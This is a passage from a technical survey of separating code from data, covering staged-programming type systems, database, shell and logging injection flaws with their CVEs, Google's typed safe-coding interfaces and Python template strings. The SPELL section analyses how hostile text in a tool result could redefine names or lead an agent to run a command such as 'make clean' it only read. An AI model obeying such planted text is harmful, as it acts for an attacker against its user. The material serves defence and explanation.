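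MetaML also lets code refer to any variable that already has a value, a feature that Taha and Sheard call cross-stage persistence. The function that takes x and returns `<x>` is therefore legal for every type, so MetaML has the general conversion from values to code that Davies and Pfenning's system lacks. This doesn't reintroduce injection, because the value enters the code as a sealed constant and a string remains a string. A language can therefore allow values to be turned into code and still prevent injection, but any operation that reads a string's characters as program text must show this in its type.

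Open code creates a different problem. In `<fun x -> ~(run <x>)>`, the program tries to run the fragment `<x>` while it is still building the function, before x has a value. Taha and Sheard gave `run` a special typing rule to exclude such cases. Storage cells that a program can overwrite make the problem harder:

```
let r = ref <1> in
<fun x -> ~(r := <x>; <x>)>;
deref r
```

The first line creates a cell that holds the code `<1>`. The second line stores `<x>` in the cell while building the function. The last line takes `<x>` out again, leaving a code fragment that refers to an x that no longer exists. Researchers call this scope extrusion. *Handling Scope Checks (Extended Version)* (2026) cites a case from LMS, a code-generation system for Scala. The LMS developers used such effects to move code around during optimisation and accidentally produced code with unbound variables.

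An environment classifier is a label for the scope that a code fragment depends on. *Refined^2 Environment Classifiers* (Murase and Igarashi, 2026) uses `<int@γ>` for code that yields an integer and may use the variables of scope γ, and `<int@!>` for code that yields an integer and uses no local variables. In the example, the cell has type `<int@!>`, but the type of `<x>` names the scope of x, so the assignment is a type error. Contextual types instead list the permitted variables, and a program must supply a value or an expression for each one before running the code. `box` is the special case in which the list is empty.

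Earlier classifier systems could fail to track a variable inside a second layer of brackets. The fragment `<let y = <x> in 10>` yields an integer, and its outer type need not mention the scope of x. Murase and Igarashi fixed this by giving the classifiers scopes of their own, so a program can't use the label for x's scope where that label is not visible. They proved that well-typed programs in their language don't go wrong in this way, and that the code they generate can stand alone as a well-typed program. The proofs, which were checked with the proof assistant Rocq, cover the formal language. Murase and Igarashi developed its demonstration software with extensive help from AI coding tools, and reviewed and tested it themselves.

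An extruded variable is much less dangerous than an injection, because it can make generated code fail but does not turn outside text into a command. The languages programmers use have mostly accepted the risk. Pickering (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction Between Elaboration And Quotation*, observes that modern implementations leave out the extensions researchers proposed to prevent scope extrusion.

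### A gap in Typed Template Haskell

Pickering studied a mismatch between code types and the rest of a large language, Haskell. Typed Template Haskell adds quotation and splicing to Haskell, and `Code Int` is its type for code that yields an integer. GHC, the main Haskell compiler, splices code while compiling the program. Typed Template Haskell has no `run` operation, so a string that arrives after compilation can't become part of the generated code.

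The type `Code T` should guarantee that splicing the code gives a program of type T. Pickering found that it does not. One example cleans up the text of a number by reading it as an integer and printing it again. Haskell's `read` and `show` functions work for many types, so the programmer quotes each of them separately with a type that fixes the choice:

```
qread :: Code (String → Int)
qshow :: Code (Int → String)
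```

GHC accepts both quotations and a third that joins them. When the programmer splices the third, GHC 8.10.1 rejects it as ambiguous, because the quotation kept the names `read` and `show` but not the compiler's decision that the value passed between them is an integer.

*A Specification for Typed Template Haskell* (Pickering, Löh and Wu, 2021) traces a related failure to hidden arguments. A function that prints values of an unspecified type needs evidence that the type is printable, which its signature expresses as the constraint `Show a`. GHC passes this evidence as a hidden argument, a table of functions. If a quotation uses `show`, the generated program needs the table when it runs, but the constraint supplies it while the code is being generated. Using the table in the quotation breaks the same rule that stops an ordinary variable from entering a `box`, but GHC didn't apply that rule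 to hidden arguments.

They propose a new kind of constraint, `CodeC (Show a)`, which makes the evidence available to the generated program instead of the generator. The compiler then rejects the faulty signature at the definition, where the programmer can see the cause. Pickering adds in his thesis that quotations need an internal form that keeps the types the compiler has worked out.

In both examples, GHC caught the error when it checked the spliced code, so no wrong program ran and no string became code. But the examples broke the guarantee that a generator which passes the type checker always produces a program that passes too. Proofs about a small language with code types had not covered type classes, which Haskell programs use constantly.

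### Well-typed harm and the return to text

Code types control where code comes from, but they don't check whether running it is a good idea. `makeCopy` will copy a private file if somebody supplies its name, since every file name is a valid string. A function that deletes a directory can have the same type, `Unit → Unit`, as one that copies a file. A box type also doesn't record which source supplied a value, unlike the labels in the LLMbda calculus, a small formal language for describing agents.

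The guarantee also ends when code leaves the program that built it. Another process can't receive a tree directly. The sender has to print the tree as text, and the receiver has to parse it, so the old problem returns unless

parse(print(t)) = t for every tree t that the generator can produce.

For a leaf that holds a string, this is the condition for correct escaping. For example, if the generated copy program has to run as a shell script on another machine, the printer must escape the file name by the shell's rules. As in StringBorg, a programmer can't forget to escape one value, but an error in the printer affects every program the generator sends out.

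Taha and Sheard also found that, with cross-stage persistence, code that holds a sealed constant may depend on a value in the memory of the machine that built it. If that value is a function, there may be no way to print it. For MetaML, they simply assumed that the computing environment stays the same between stages. Murase and Igarashi's theorem about standalone code removes this dependence for their language, but somebody still has to write a correct printer.

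### SPELL: an agent whose context is a program

These limits matter for a recent agent design that keeps all its text inside a Lisp program. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, introduced SPELL, a Lisp dialect based on the language Clojure. On each turn, the harness sends the model the beginning of a program, and the model writes the rest. The harness joins the two texts, parses the result and runs it. If the program calls a tool, the output appears in the next turn's program as a definition:

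```
(def page "text of the web page")
```

To SPELL's evaluator, the web page is a string literal, and any code quoted in it is only mentioned.

An agent's history also contains commands that it has already run and should not run again. SPELL handles these with `quote`. The model writes a tool call as a quoted expression, and a standard wrapper passes only the last expression of the program to `eval`. Functions with outside effects, such as writing a file or calling the model, are available only within that `eval`. Once the harness or the model adds something after a tool call, the call stays in the program as a record and no longer runs.

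Models can work this way without special training. O'Connor's agent, using GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort, solved 171 of the 300 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Lite, while OpenAI's Codex CLI solved 172 with the same model and effort. The agent did much worse on AppWorld, a test of everyday computer use, scoring 42.1% against 63.2%. These experiments measured task success, so they are not evidence of how SPELL handles hostile text.

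SPELL has the tree structure of Lisp but lacks the guarantee that a code type provides. Its program is text between turns, so the code that prints tool results has to meet the condition above. If that code mishandled a quotation mark in a web page, the rest of the page would become part of the program. This text would come before the last expression, where it could not call an effect function directly, but it might redefine a name that the last expression uses. A tool result that is a list also needs a quote in front of it, for the same reason that the slot in the Lisp template does.

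Like Clojure, SPELL does not check types before a program runs. Its `read-string` function parses a string as SPELL code, but no type distinguishes it from functions that only process text. The documentation available to the model says to use `read-string` only "on data you control", not on untrusted input. This warning may well help, but only if the model looks it up and follows it, perhaps just after reading a hostile page.

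SPELL programs can also call evaluators outside the language. `io/sh` passes a string to a shell, where a file name that was safe as a literal in SPELL can become a command. `io/exec` takes an argument list instead, which is safer for untrusted names. But O'Connor put both functions in the same group, `io-exec`, so a user who grants the whole group to give the agent `io/exec` also grants `io/sh`. Without the group, the agent has neither function and can't run tests.

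Adding a static code type to SPELL would prevent `read-string` from turning strings into code, or at least make that conversion visible. It would not stop the model from reading "Run `make clean` before you build" in a string literal and writing a call to `make clean` as its next expression. Davies and Pfenning guarantee that all the code comes from boxes the programmer wrote, but in SPELL the model writes the program.

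## The record of injection flaws in databases, shells and templates

A code type keeps strings out of a program only if the printers, parsers and libraries around the program work correctly. Public records of software flaws show how such components have failed. Most of these flaws have a number in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

The catalogue lists the flaws that somebody found and reported, but nobody counts the programs that used the same function for years without trouble. One entry may concern a rarely used plugin, and another a library included in thousands of products. Developers therefore can't use the catalogue to measure how much safer one design is than another. A single case is still informative, because one string that changes the parse refutes a guarantee of safety "by construction", and the cause is usually a component that people had trusted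 without thinking about it.

### PHP's magic quotes

PHP, a programming language for websites, had a `magic_quotes` setting that worked mainly by putting a backslash before quotation marks in visitors' data. The setting relied on PHP's input handling to separate code from data as the data entered the program. It was on by default in PHP 5.2, according to *Request for Comments* (Olson, 2008), a proposal to remove it.

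The added backslash had a different effect in each place the text went. The surname O'Brien became `O\'Brien`. In a MySQL query, the backslash makes the quote an ordinary character, so the database stores the right name. PostgreSQL, in its standard mode, treats the backslash as an ordinary character, so the quote ends the string. In an email, the recipient sees a stray backslash. The PHP Manual says that fixing such emails may take excessive use of a function that strips backslashes. If a program then puts the stripped text into a query, the query is no longer protected.

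Programmers also couldn't assume the setting was on. According to the manual, PHP's sample configuration for development enabled it, while the one for live websites disabled it, mainly for speed. A programmer could therefore publish a site without the escaping it had during testing.

Olson reported that PHP's developers generally agreed that people should stop using magic quotes. The main worry was the sudden change of default from on to off, since a site that relied on the setting would lose its escaping. PHP removed the feature in version 5.4.0, which Poll dates to 2012. The manual's page on *Magic Quotes* recommends escaping data when the program needs it, since by then the text's destination is known.

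### PostgreSQL's quoting functions

Even at the right moment, escaping works only if the escape function interprets text the way the parser does. PostgreSQL supplies escape functions in libpq, its official client library, and developers trusted them to keep any value inside its quotation marks. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) lists four of these functions that failed to do so, in every version the project then supported.

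This fault, like the two PostgreSQL vulnerabilities from 2006, involved multibyte characters. The quoting functions did not check thoroughly for invalid UTF-8 characters, so a byte identical to a quotation mark could pass through unescaped inside an invalid character. PostgreSQL's command-line program, psql, could then read that byte as a quotation mark and end the string early.

According to the release notes (PostgreSQL, 2025), quoted text was harmless if a program sent it straight to the server, because the server checks the encoding. The same project maintains the quoting functions, the server and psql, yet the functions' output was unsafe in psql. Psql also has a command that runs shell commands, so an attacker who broke out of the SQL string could use it to take over the shell.

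In *pgsql*, the message that accompanied the fix, Freund describes two changes. Functions that can report an error now do so in more cases. Functions that can't report an error replace the invalid bytes with a sequence that can't end the quotation and that the server will always reject. PostgreSQL warns that this works only if the quoting function, the server and any program between them agree on the encoding.

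A week later, PostgreSQL (2025) acknowledged "one serious oversight" in the repair. Two of the functions now ignored the length that the caller specified and read to the end of the string, which could add unwanted text to the output.

The discovery also shows how incomplete the catalogue can be. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) recounts that the security company's researchers were studying attacks on BeyondTrust's remote-access products. In every scenario they tested, taking control of the machine also required the then-unknown PostgreSQL flaw. BeyondTrust had already blocked the attacks with a patch in December 2024, but the flaw remained in PostgreSQL until Rapid7 reported it the following month.

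### Sending the statement and the values separately

A parameterised query avoids escaping. The program writes a statement with a placeholder where the value belongs:

```
SELECT card_type FROM customers WHERE surname = ?
```

The database driver, a library that handles communication with the database, sends this text to the server, which parses it into a tree with an empty slot. The driver then sends the surname as a separate value, and the server puts it in the slot without parsing it as SQL. No value can change the tree this way, and the apostrophe in O'Brien needs no escaping.

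*Hack the Elephant One Bite at a Time*, by PT SWARM researchers at the security company Positive Technologies, uses MySQL server logs to show how a real parameterised query differs from PHP's imitation of one. A real parameterised query produces one log entry when the server prepares the statement, with the question mark still in it, and another when the server executes it. The imitation produces a single entry, in which the value is already inside the SQL text, between quotation marks.

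Where a driver really sends values this way, ordinary SQL injection through those values is impossible, even by attacks nobody has thought of yet, because the method doesn't rely on a list of dangerous characters. The driver and server must still agree on where each value begins and ends, and nothing can evaluate the value later. For example, a stored procedure can still join a value into new SQL text and run it.

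SQL injection has continued partly because programs don't always use parameterized queries. Poll observes that programmers who know the benefits of these queries may still join strings because it is convenient. Rapid7 describes one such flaw, CVE-2026-60137, in the publishing system WordPress, which put a search parameter directly into a query if it arrived as a single string. Validation normally prevented this, but another flaw let the lists of checks and handlers become misaligned, so WordPress could run a request under the wrong handler and skip the validation.

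### Names in the statement

A placeholder can stand only for a value. hashkitten (2025), in *A Novel Technique for SQL Injection in PDO's Prepared Statements*, points out that programs can't send column and table names as parameters, so developers have to put them in the statement itself. The server needs these names to work out what the statement means. If visitors may choose which column to sort by, the program can compare their choice with a fixed list and insert its own copy of the matching name, so the visitor's text never enters the statement.

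The website system Drupal twice let in visitors' text by a less obvious route. Its database layer accepts a list of values and writes a named placeholder for each into an SQL statement. Developers trusted this layer to build the statement only from text Drupal itself wrote. NVD's *CVE-2014-3704* records that the function `expandArguments` built statements incorrectly from arrays with specially chosen keys. Keys are the labels for items in a PHP array. They can be numbers or arbitrary strings, and here they came from outside.

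The same mistake returned in 2026, in Drupal's separate code for case-insensitive comparisons on PostgreSQL. Searchlight Cyber's *Keys to the Kingdom* (2026) traces how this code added each array item's key to the name of its placeholder. The programmers had expected the keys 0, 1, 2 and so on. But a visitor could send the login page a JSON object in place of a user name, and PHP turned the object into an array with the visitor's own keys. Those keys became part of the SQL text before the driver attached any values.

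Each value still had its placeholder, but the attack came through the keys. The fix adds seven lines that discard the keys and renumber the items. Sites on MySQL and SQLite had been safe because their queries went through `expandArguments`. That function was at fault in 2014, but by now it took its numbers from an internal counter. Drupal (2026) confirmed that anonymous visitors could exploit the new flaw and reported attempts to do so within two days of the fix.

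### Imitation parameters

PHP programs often access databases through PDO, a common interface to several database systems. For MySQL, PDO by default only imitates parameterised queries. It escapes each value, puts it in place of its placeholder and sends the server a single string, so the statement and values are separate only in the developer's code.

To do this, PDO has to find the placeholders. A question mark may also occur in a quoted string or a comment:

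```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ? /* add publisher? */
```

PDO should replace only the first question mark here, so it has its own small SQL parser, which must end every string, name and comment in the same place as the database's parser. hashkitten found cases where the two parsers differed.

Suppose a program inserts a correctly quoted column name, chosen by the visitor, into a query and uses a placeholder for another value. Neither would cause trouble alone, but if PDO misjudges where the column name ends, it may treat a question mark inside the name as a placeholder and insert the other value there. That value is escaped as a string, but different characters are special inside a column name.

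Up to version 8.3, PHP used one such parser for every database, modelled on MySQL. It did not recognise the backticks that MySQL puts around column names, and it treated the backslash as an escape character in every string, including PostgreSQL's. If a developer had switched on imitation for PostgreSQL, the parser could therefore misread even text that PDO's own quoting function had handled correctly. PHP 8.4 introduced a separate parser for each database, but the one for MySQL still misread names containing a null byte (a byte with the value zero). Switching off the imitation prevents these attacks. hashkitten also advises developers who leave it on never to mix hand-built SQL with placeholders.

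PDO's driver for the Firebird database always uses the server's real prepared statements, but it first splits the statement into pieces and reassembles it. PT SWARM found that the driver copied the pieces with a C function that stops at a null byte. The quoting function worked correctly, but if a program inserted a quoted value containing a null byte into the statement, the driver dropped the closing quotation mark, and the database read the following SQL as part of the string. The next quoted value could then end that string and become code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-14179* (2026) lists the repaired versions, which copy each piece by its actual length.

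The PostgreSQL driver pgx, written for the Go programming language, has an optional "simple protocol" that also pastes values into the statement. If a minus sign comes directly before a placeholder and the value is negative, the two minus signs together start an SQL comment. GitLab's *CVE-2024-27289* (2024) shows that this could change the query if there was a second value on the same line. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41889* (2026) records that the driver could also mistake text inside one kind of quoted string for a placeholder, though this is unlikely outside a contrived example, according to the advisory. Neither flaw affects pgx's default mode, which sends values separately from the statement.

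### Lengths in database protocols

Even a driver that sends values separately has to mark where each message ends. A PostgreSQL message consists of a one-byte type, a four-byte length and the content. Four bytes can hold numbers up to 2³² − 1, which limits a message to about 4 GB.

In pgx, the code that wrote the length kept only the lowest 32 bits. For a message of n bytes, the field therefore contained

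n mod 2³².

*SQL Injection Isn't Dead* (Gerste, 2024) describes a message of 2³² + 4 bytes, including the length field. The driver writes the length as 4, which covers only the length field, so the server treats the message as empty and reads its content as a new message. An attacker who controls that content can supply a complete SQL statement. The attack doesn't depend on a quoting mistake, because the server never processes the attacker's bytes as a value.

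NVD records the flaw in pgx as CVE-2024-27304. The developers fixed it in versions 4.18.2 and 5.5.4, and users who can't update can have their programs reject input large enough to push a message past 4 GB. Many websites limit the size of requests, but Gerste found ways around such limits. For example, some servers check the size of compressed data only before unpacking it. Harbor, a widely used system for storing software packages, was vulnerable in its default configuration, and attackers didn't need to log in.

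Gerste's survey is unusual in reporting how many libraries it examined as well as how many were flawed. Of 13 PostgreSQL drivers, 11 mishandled the length, but only five were exploitable, partly because languages such as JavaScript and Java don't allow strings long enough to trigger the fault. The survey doesn't cover how many applications accept input of that size. RustSec's *Binary Protocol Misinterpretation caused by Truncating or Overflowing Casts* later reported a similar problem in sqlx, a Rust database library.

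### Argument arrays on Unix and Windows

Programs that start other programs have a structured interface too. On Unix systems such as Linux and macOS, the call that starts a program takes an array of arguments. The operating system keeps code and data in separate items of the array by copying each argument into the new program's memory as its own string, and no shell parses them. The receiving program can still incorrectly interpret an argument that begins with a dash as an option.

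The Windows call for starting a program takes a single command-line string instead of an argument array. A programming language that offers an argument array has to join the items into that string, adding quotation marks and escapes, and the new program has to split it again. Most programs follow the same convention for splitting, so the items usually arrive intact.

Batch files, which are scripts for the Windows command interpreter `cmd.exe`, are an exception. When a program starts a batch file, Windows runs it with `cmd.exe`, which splits the command line by its own rules and treats some characters as commands or as references to variables. The Rust project had promised in its documentation that arguments would reach the new program unchanged and that no shell would evaluate them. But the standard library's escaping for batch files was inadequate, so an attacker who controlled an argument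 could run other commands (CVE-2024-24576).

The rules of `cmd.exe` are so complicated that Rust's developers found no escaping method that was correct in all cases. In Rust 1.77.2, released in April 2024, they improved the escaping and made the library return an error for any argument it can't escape safely.

Several other languages had the same problem. It matters for agents because some common developer tools are batch files on Windows. The package manager `npm`, for instance, normally starts from `npm.cmd`. The same harness code that passes text to `npm` as an argument array may avoid the shell on Linux but go through `cmd.exe` on Windows.

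### Log4Shell

Programs write logs so that people can later read what happened. A web server might record the name of each visitor's browser, which the visitor's computer supplies and can set to anything. The programmer sees this text as data that the logging library only has to store.

Log4j, a widely used logging library for Java, also worked as a template engine. It replaced markers called lookups with other information, such as the version of Java in use. This is useful in configuration files written by an administrator, but Log4j also searched the finished log messages for lookups. A website visitor could therefore put a lookup in the browser name sent to the site, and Log4j would carry it out when the name was logged. One type of lookup fetched an object from a server whose address was in the lookup, which on many systems let an attacker load and run code. The flaw, CVE-2021-44228,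 became public in December 2021 and is known as Log4Shell.

Log4j's own placeholders gave programmers no better protection. A program could pass the fixed message and the browser name as separate arguments, much as in a parameterised query, but Log4j then inserted the name into the message and searched the combined text. Claude Code avoids this mistake by scanning a skill file only once.

Log4j's developers disabled lookups in messages by default in version 2.15.0, but some non-default configurations still evaluated lookups in other data from visitors. Version 2.16.0 removed lookups from messages altogether. Few programmers knew that the library would evaluate the text at all, so they could not have fixed the flaw by escaping more carefully for the log file.

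### Where the separation broke down

In several of these cases, an interface kept inputs separate, but a component later joined them or parsed them again. PDO and pgx's simple protocol pasted separate values into SQL text. Libraries on Windows turned an argument array into a command line for `cmd.exe` to split, and Log4j merged a value into a message before searching the message for lookups. The length overflow fits this pattern less closely. The driver kept the statement and the value separate, but all messages travel in one stream of bytes, which the server has to divide correctly.

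The Drupal flaws don't fit this pattern. Visitors' text entered the statement before the driver saw it, so even a perfect driver and server would have run the altered query. WordPress inserted a value directly into SQL, while magic quotes and PostgreSQL's quoting functions never offered separate fields for code and data. In the Firebird case, the driver's reassembly caused the failure, but the program had already joined its values to the statement. The pattern therefore accounts for many failures of structured interfaces, but not for programs that put outside text in the code field themselves. Without a total count to compare them against, these cases can't establish which kind is more common.

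A developer has to check for both by looking at the text that reaches the evaluator. PHP code that uses PDO looks the same whether the parameters are real or emulated, but the database server's log shows the difference.

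## Large-scale use of typed interfaces in place of strings

Checking the text that reaches an evaluator is practical for one program but harder at Google, which has tens of thousands of web developers. Companies usually respond to injection flaws by training programmers to escape data and then searching for the places they missed. Google's security engineers instead changed the functions that programmers call, so most code that pastes outside text into a query or web page no longer compiles.

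In *Safe Coding*, Kern (2025), who works at Google, argues that training falls short because even well-trained programmers can't reliably keep track of what makes a query safe. A function that runs SQL is safe only if its caller built the query safely, and the function's signature doesn't show this requirement. If a function called `getWidgetsBy` takes a search condition as a string and pastes it into a query, the same hidden requirement applies to `getWidgetsBy` and to every function that passes a string on to it. Whether one line is safe can therefore depend on code that another team wrote in a distant part of the program.

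### A type that few functions can create

The remedy starts with a wrapper type, an object that holds a private string. Because the string is private, only code in the wrapper's own module can create or change a wrapper. That module offers a few functions, called builders, each producing only text that is safe for a particular evaluator. A new interface to the evaluator accepts the wrapper type and rejects ordinary strings. A compiler check forbids the old interface except in a short list of files, and security engineers review each addition to the list.

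A wrapper is a simpler alternative to a code type. It holds text instead of a tree, and the type checker can't check that text's grammar, but programmers can add a wrapper to a language they already use.

### Query text from compile-time constants

For SQL, Google's rule is that query text may come only from the program's own source code, while outside values go in as parameters. The difficulty is that a string carries no record of where it came from. Kern describes a way to enforce the rule in the programming language Go, where a name that begins with a lower-case letter is private to its package. A minimal version looks like this, leaving out the code that opens the database:

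```go
package safesql

type constant string

type TrustedSqlString struct{ text string }

func New(c constant) TrustedSqlString {
    return TrustedSqlString{string(c)}
}

func (q TrustedSqlString) Append(c constant) TrustedSqlString {
    return TrustedSqlString{q.text + string(c)}
}

type DB struct{ db *sql.DB }

func (d DB) Query(q TrustedSqlString, args ...any) (*sql.Rows, error) {
    return d.db.Query(q.text, args...)
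}
```

A programmer in another package can write the first of these calls but not the second:

```go
safesql.New("SELECT card_type FROM customers WHERE surname = ?")

safesql.New("SELECT card_type FROM customers WHERE surname = " + surname)
```

Go does not give a quoted literal a fixed type until the program uses it, so the compiler can treat the first argument as a `constant`. The variable `surname` already has the type `string`, which makes the whole second argument a `string`, and Go never converts a `string` to another named type automatically. The programmer could normally convert it explicitly by writing the type's name, but `constant` is private to `safesql`. Kern calls `constant` a type alias, but in Go an alias is a second name for the same type and would accept every string. Java has no equivalent, so Google uses a separate compile-time check there.

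A short induction proves that this works. `New` produces text that appears in the source code, and `Append` joins two pieces of such text, so every `TrustedSqlString` consists entirely of text from the source code. The surname can therefore reach the server only as a parameter. The design passes the "by construction" test for every surname, provided that the Go compiler, the `safesql` package, the ban on the old interface, the driver and the server all work correctly. Programmers must also pick column names from a fixed list, because a visitor's text can't become query text.

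A determined programmer can still get around it. Kern's example is a function that looks up each character of an untrusted string in a table of one-character literals and appends the results. Davies and Pfenning's system has no such loophole, because each box holds a complete expression and a program can't assemble code from loose quotation marks. In Go, a programmer can also get around the method with reflection, which lets a program handle types it can't name. According to Kern, this has not been a significant problem at Google, because such code looks obviously wrong. The method is meant to stop honest mistakes by trusted programmers, and Kern does not recommend it where programmers may be hostile.

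### Escaping by context in web pages

Web pages need more than constants and parameters, because HTML has no placeholder that a browser fills in later. In cross-site scripting (XSS), a page includes outside text that the browser then runs as a script. Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (2021), describe Google's defence against XSS in the scripts that run in the browser. It uses six wrapper types, since text that is safe in one part of a page can be dangerous in another. The main builder is a template engine. This template has three slots:

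```html
<p>You searched for {query}</p>
<a href="{site}">Visit the site</a>
<script src="{plugin}"></script>
```

The engine parses the fixed text to find out where each slot is. In the first slot, it replaces characters such as angle brackets with codes, so that the browser displays them as text. In the second slot, it also has to check what kind of address it has received, because some web addresses make the browser run a script when clicked, and they may contain no character that HTML escaping would change. In the third slot, the browser will run whatever it finds at the address. An address that is safe to visit may be unsafe to load code from, so this slot needs a value of a stricter type, `TrustedResourceUrl`.

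A template engine escapes text at the point where its destination is known, unlike PHP's magic quotes, and Google's engine does not let programmers turn the escaping off. The engine inserts a value unchanged if it already has the right wrapper type for its slot, such as `SafeHtml`. This protection depends on the engine and the browser dividing the page into parts at the same places.

Programmers can also build wrapped values from literals, or pass text through a sanitiser, which deletes anything that might run and so sometimes deletes harmless content too. For the remaining cases, a builder accepts any string, but the compiler rejects calls to it unless a security engineer has approved the file.

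### Trusted Types in the browser

The compiler can't catch everything, because the type systems of JavaScript and its typed variant TypeScript have gaps. Wang and colleagues show that two lines of TypeScript can disguise a forbidden assignment as a permitted one. A page may also load a library that never went through Google's compiler.

Trusted Types, a web standard that grew out of this work, moves the check into the browser. A site turns it on by sending a header with its pages. If a script then assigns an ordinary string to `innerHTML`, the property that replaces part of a page with new HTML, the browser raises an error instead of parsing the string. Scripts must instead assign a special object that can only be created by functions the site has registered, called "policies". The header can also restrict which policies a page may register.

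This covers every script on the page, including third-party libraries. It does not check whether the policies are safe, so a policy that wraps its input unchanged gives no protection. But reviewers have far less to read, because a large site may have thousands of assignments and only a handful of policies.

### Defects before and after

The most detailed figures concern a single Google product, which a few tens of front-end engineers were developing. Wang and colleagues counted the XSS flaws found in its browser code:

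| Period | XSS flaws |
|---|---|
| Year before adoption | 10 |
| Year during adoption | 2 |
| Year after adoption | 1 |

The drop is unlikely to be due to luck. If each of the 11 flaws found in the first and last years had been equally likely to turn up in either year, the probability of a split at least this favourable would be 12/2,048, or about 0.6%. But no comparable product kept the old interface, so the figures can't show what caused the drop. Engineers spent about a year rewriting the code, and the rewrite itself may have removed flaws. The outside researchers who report many of Google's flaws may also have turned to other products. Finally, the team was among the first to adopt the method, and teams that volunteer early may be more careful.

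The company-wide data address some of these doubts. After Google made the checks mandatory in early 2018, XSS in browser code fell steadily as a share of serious flaws reported from outside the company. Meanwhile, a growing proportion of the XSS flaws came from old code that did not use the new interfaces, even though the amount of such code was shrinking. A general improvement, such as better browser defences, should have helped old and new code alike, so it does not easily explain this shift. The remaining alternative explanation is that researchers had had less time to find the flaws in new code.

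That explanation has become less plausible with time. Kern reports that hundreds of complex applications built on the hardened frameworks have together averaged less than one XSS report a year over the past several years. Hundreds of applications that use the typed database interfaces have had no reported SQL injection for more than a decade. The team that built the system published these counts, which can't rule out unreported flaws. The counts are consistent with the design, since the compiler rejects the mistake that causes most injection flaws. They don't show how much of the success is due to the types and how much to the templates, reviews and browser checks that came with them.

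### Python's template strings

Python recently added part of this separation to the language itself. Python programmers often build text with f-strings, which insert values immediately, so a function that receives the result can't tell which characters came from where. Baker, van Rossum and colleagues (2024), in *PEP 750*, proposed template strings, or t-strings, which became part of Python 3.14. (A PEP is a formal proposal for changing Python.) The command from the pull-request example shows the difference:

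```python
body = "Removed the call to `make clean` from the release script."

command = f'gh pr create --body "{body}"'
subprocess.run(command, shell=True)   # the shell runs make clean

command = t"gh pr create --body {body}"
command.strings   # ("gh pr create --body ", "")
command.values    # a tuple containing the description, unchanged
```

The t-string produces a `Template` object, which stores the fixed text and the inserted values separately. It has no effect until a library renders it, and each library chooses its own rendering. A database library could turn the same kind of object into a parameterised query. For a command, the best result is an argument list with the description as its last item:

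```python
["gh", "pr", "create", "--body", body]
```

Humrich and Coghlan (2025), in *PEP 787*, proposed that `subprocess.run` should accept a template and do this automatically. The proposal's status is "Deferred" because they decided to experiment with a separate library before revising it. The release notes for Python 3.15, which came out in October 2026, list template support for the printing module `pprint` but none for `subprocess` (Python, 2026). Third-party libraries fill some of the gap. Shellsafe, a small package on PyPI, Python's package index, turns templates into argument lists, and Peck (2026), a co-author of PEP 750, has demonstrated libraries for HTML and SQL. A harness can also pass an argument list directly to `subprocess.run`, as Python programs have long done. Humrich and Coghlan describe this as safe on all platforms, but they overlook batch files on Windows.

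The debate about the proposal shows how much depends on the renderer. Humrich and Coghlan also wanted templates to work with `shell=True`, where Python would put shell quotation marks around each value and send the whole line to a shell. Suppose a programmer keeps the double quotes out of habit:

```python
subprocess.run(t'gh pr create --body "{body}"', shell=True)
```

The renderer puts the description in single quotes, but these are now inside the programmer's double quotes, where the shell treats them as ordinary characters. The shell still acts on the backticks, so `make clean` runs again. Participants in the *PEP 787* discussion on Python's forum noticed this problem with quoted file paths, and concluded that a renderer must divide the fixed text into arguments before inserting any values. They also objected that the proposed quoting follows Unix rules, which don't protect a command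 on Windows. The proposal's sample code also mistakenly quotes the fixed text along with the values, so for `t"cat {filename}"` the shell would look for a program whose name is "cat" followed by a space.

Another objection was that a programmer could mistype one letter and get the unsafe command with no warning, because `subprocess.run` already accepts ordinary strings and an f-string differs from a t-string only in its prefix letter. One participant in the *PEP 787* thread therefore suggested a separate command type that a program would build from a template, while others preferred to phase out plain strings. Google's experience favours phasing them out, since its compiler check exists to stop programmers from using the old interface by accident.

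Templates are also weaker than the Go technique in that they record which text is fixed, but not whether a programmer wrote it. Baker and colleagues let programmers write `Template(name)`, which turns any string into fixed text, and they describe loading templates from files and databases. Python's separate `LiteralString` annotation lets a type checker require text from the source code, but the running program does not enforce it.

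### Embedded languages in Wyvern

Wyvern, a research language from Carnegie Mellon University, parses the fixed text at compile time. A library can attach a grammar to a type such as `SQL` or `HTML`. Where the compiler expects a value of that type, the programmer can write SQL or HTML directly, and the compiler uses the grammar to parse it into a tree. An inserted value becomes a node of the tree and must have a type that the grammar allows there. A misplaced quotation mark in the fixed text can then cause a compile-time error, whereas a Python renderer would not encounter it until the program runs. The grammars and their parsers must be correct, and Wyvern has no record of large-scale use to compare with Google's.

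### Exceptions, old code and small projects

All these designs leave some route for plain strings, and flaws may collect there. This happened to some extent at Google, where old code accounted for a growing share of flaws. Google had chosen not to make teams rewrite everything first. Each new check automatically exempted existing violations, so old code still compiled, but no other file could start using the forbidden function without approval. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of Google's JavaScript files had an exemption, though with more than a million files in total, that could still mean thousands.

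From October 2018 to February 2019, Wang and colleagues received fewer than eight requests for new exceptions a week on average, while Google's central repository takes in about 10,000 changes to JavaScript code each week. Reviewers first check that no safe interface would do the job, then that the code is simple enough for them to establish its safety, and they may ask for changes. Review gives specialists a list of risky places whose number was previously unknown, but they can still miss something. For example, Drupal's database layer builds placeholders from array keys, so it would probably have needed an exception under Google's rules, and a reviewer would have had to notice that visitors could choose the keys.

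A few specialists at Google maintain libraries and checks that serve thousands of developers, while a small project has to maintain its own. Wang and colleagues list conditions that make adoption easier, including compulsory code review, a single repository and a single build system. A small project often has the last two, but it may have only one maintainer, who would have to review their own code. Google has published its TypeScript checker and library, so web projects can build on those.

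For small repositories, Kern suggests that a plain text search before each change can replace a compiler check. An agent harness written in Python could put all the code that starts programs in one module, which uses only argument lists, and search the rest:

```
grep -rnE 'shell=True|os\.system\(|\beval\(' src --include='*.py'
```

The build fails if the search finds a match outside a list of approved files. A check like this would have flagged the call to `eval` in vLLM's tool-call parser. It also flags comments that mention `shell=True` and PyTorch's harmless `model.eval()`. It misses functions imported under another name and shells that a third-party library starts internally. Setup takes a few minutes, and most of the ongoing work is reading each match before adding a file to the list.

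## Reported cases of agent software running text it should only have loaded

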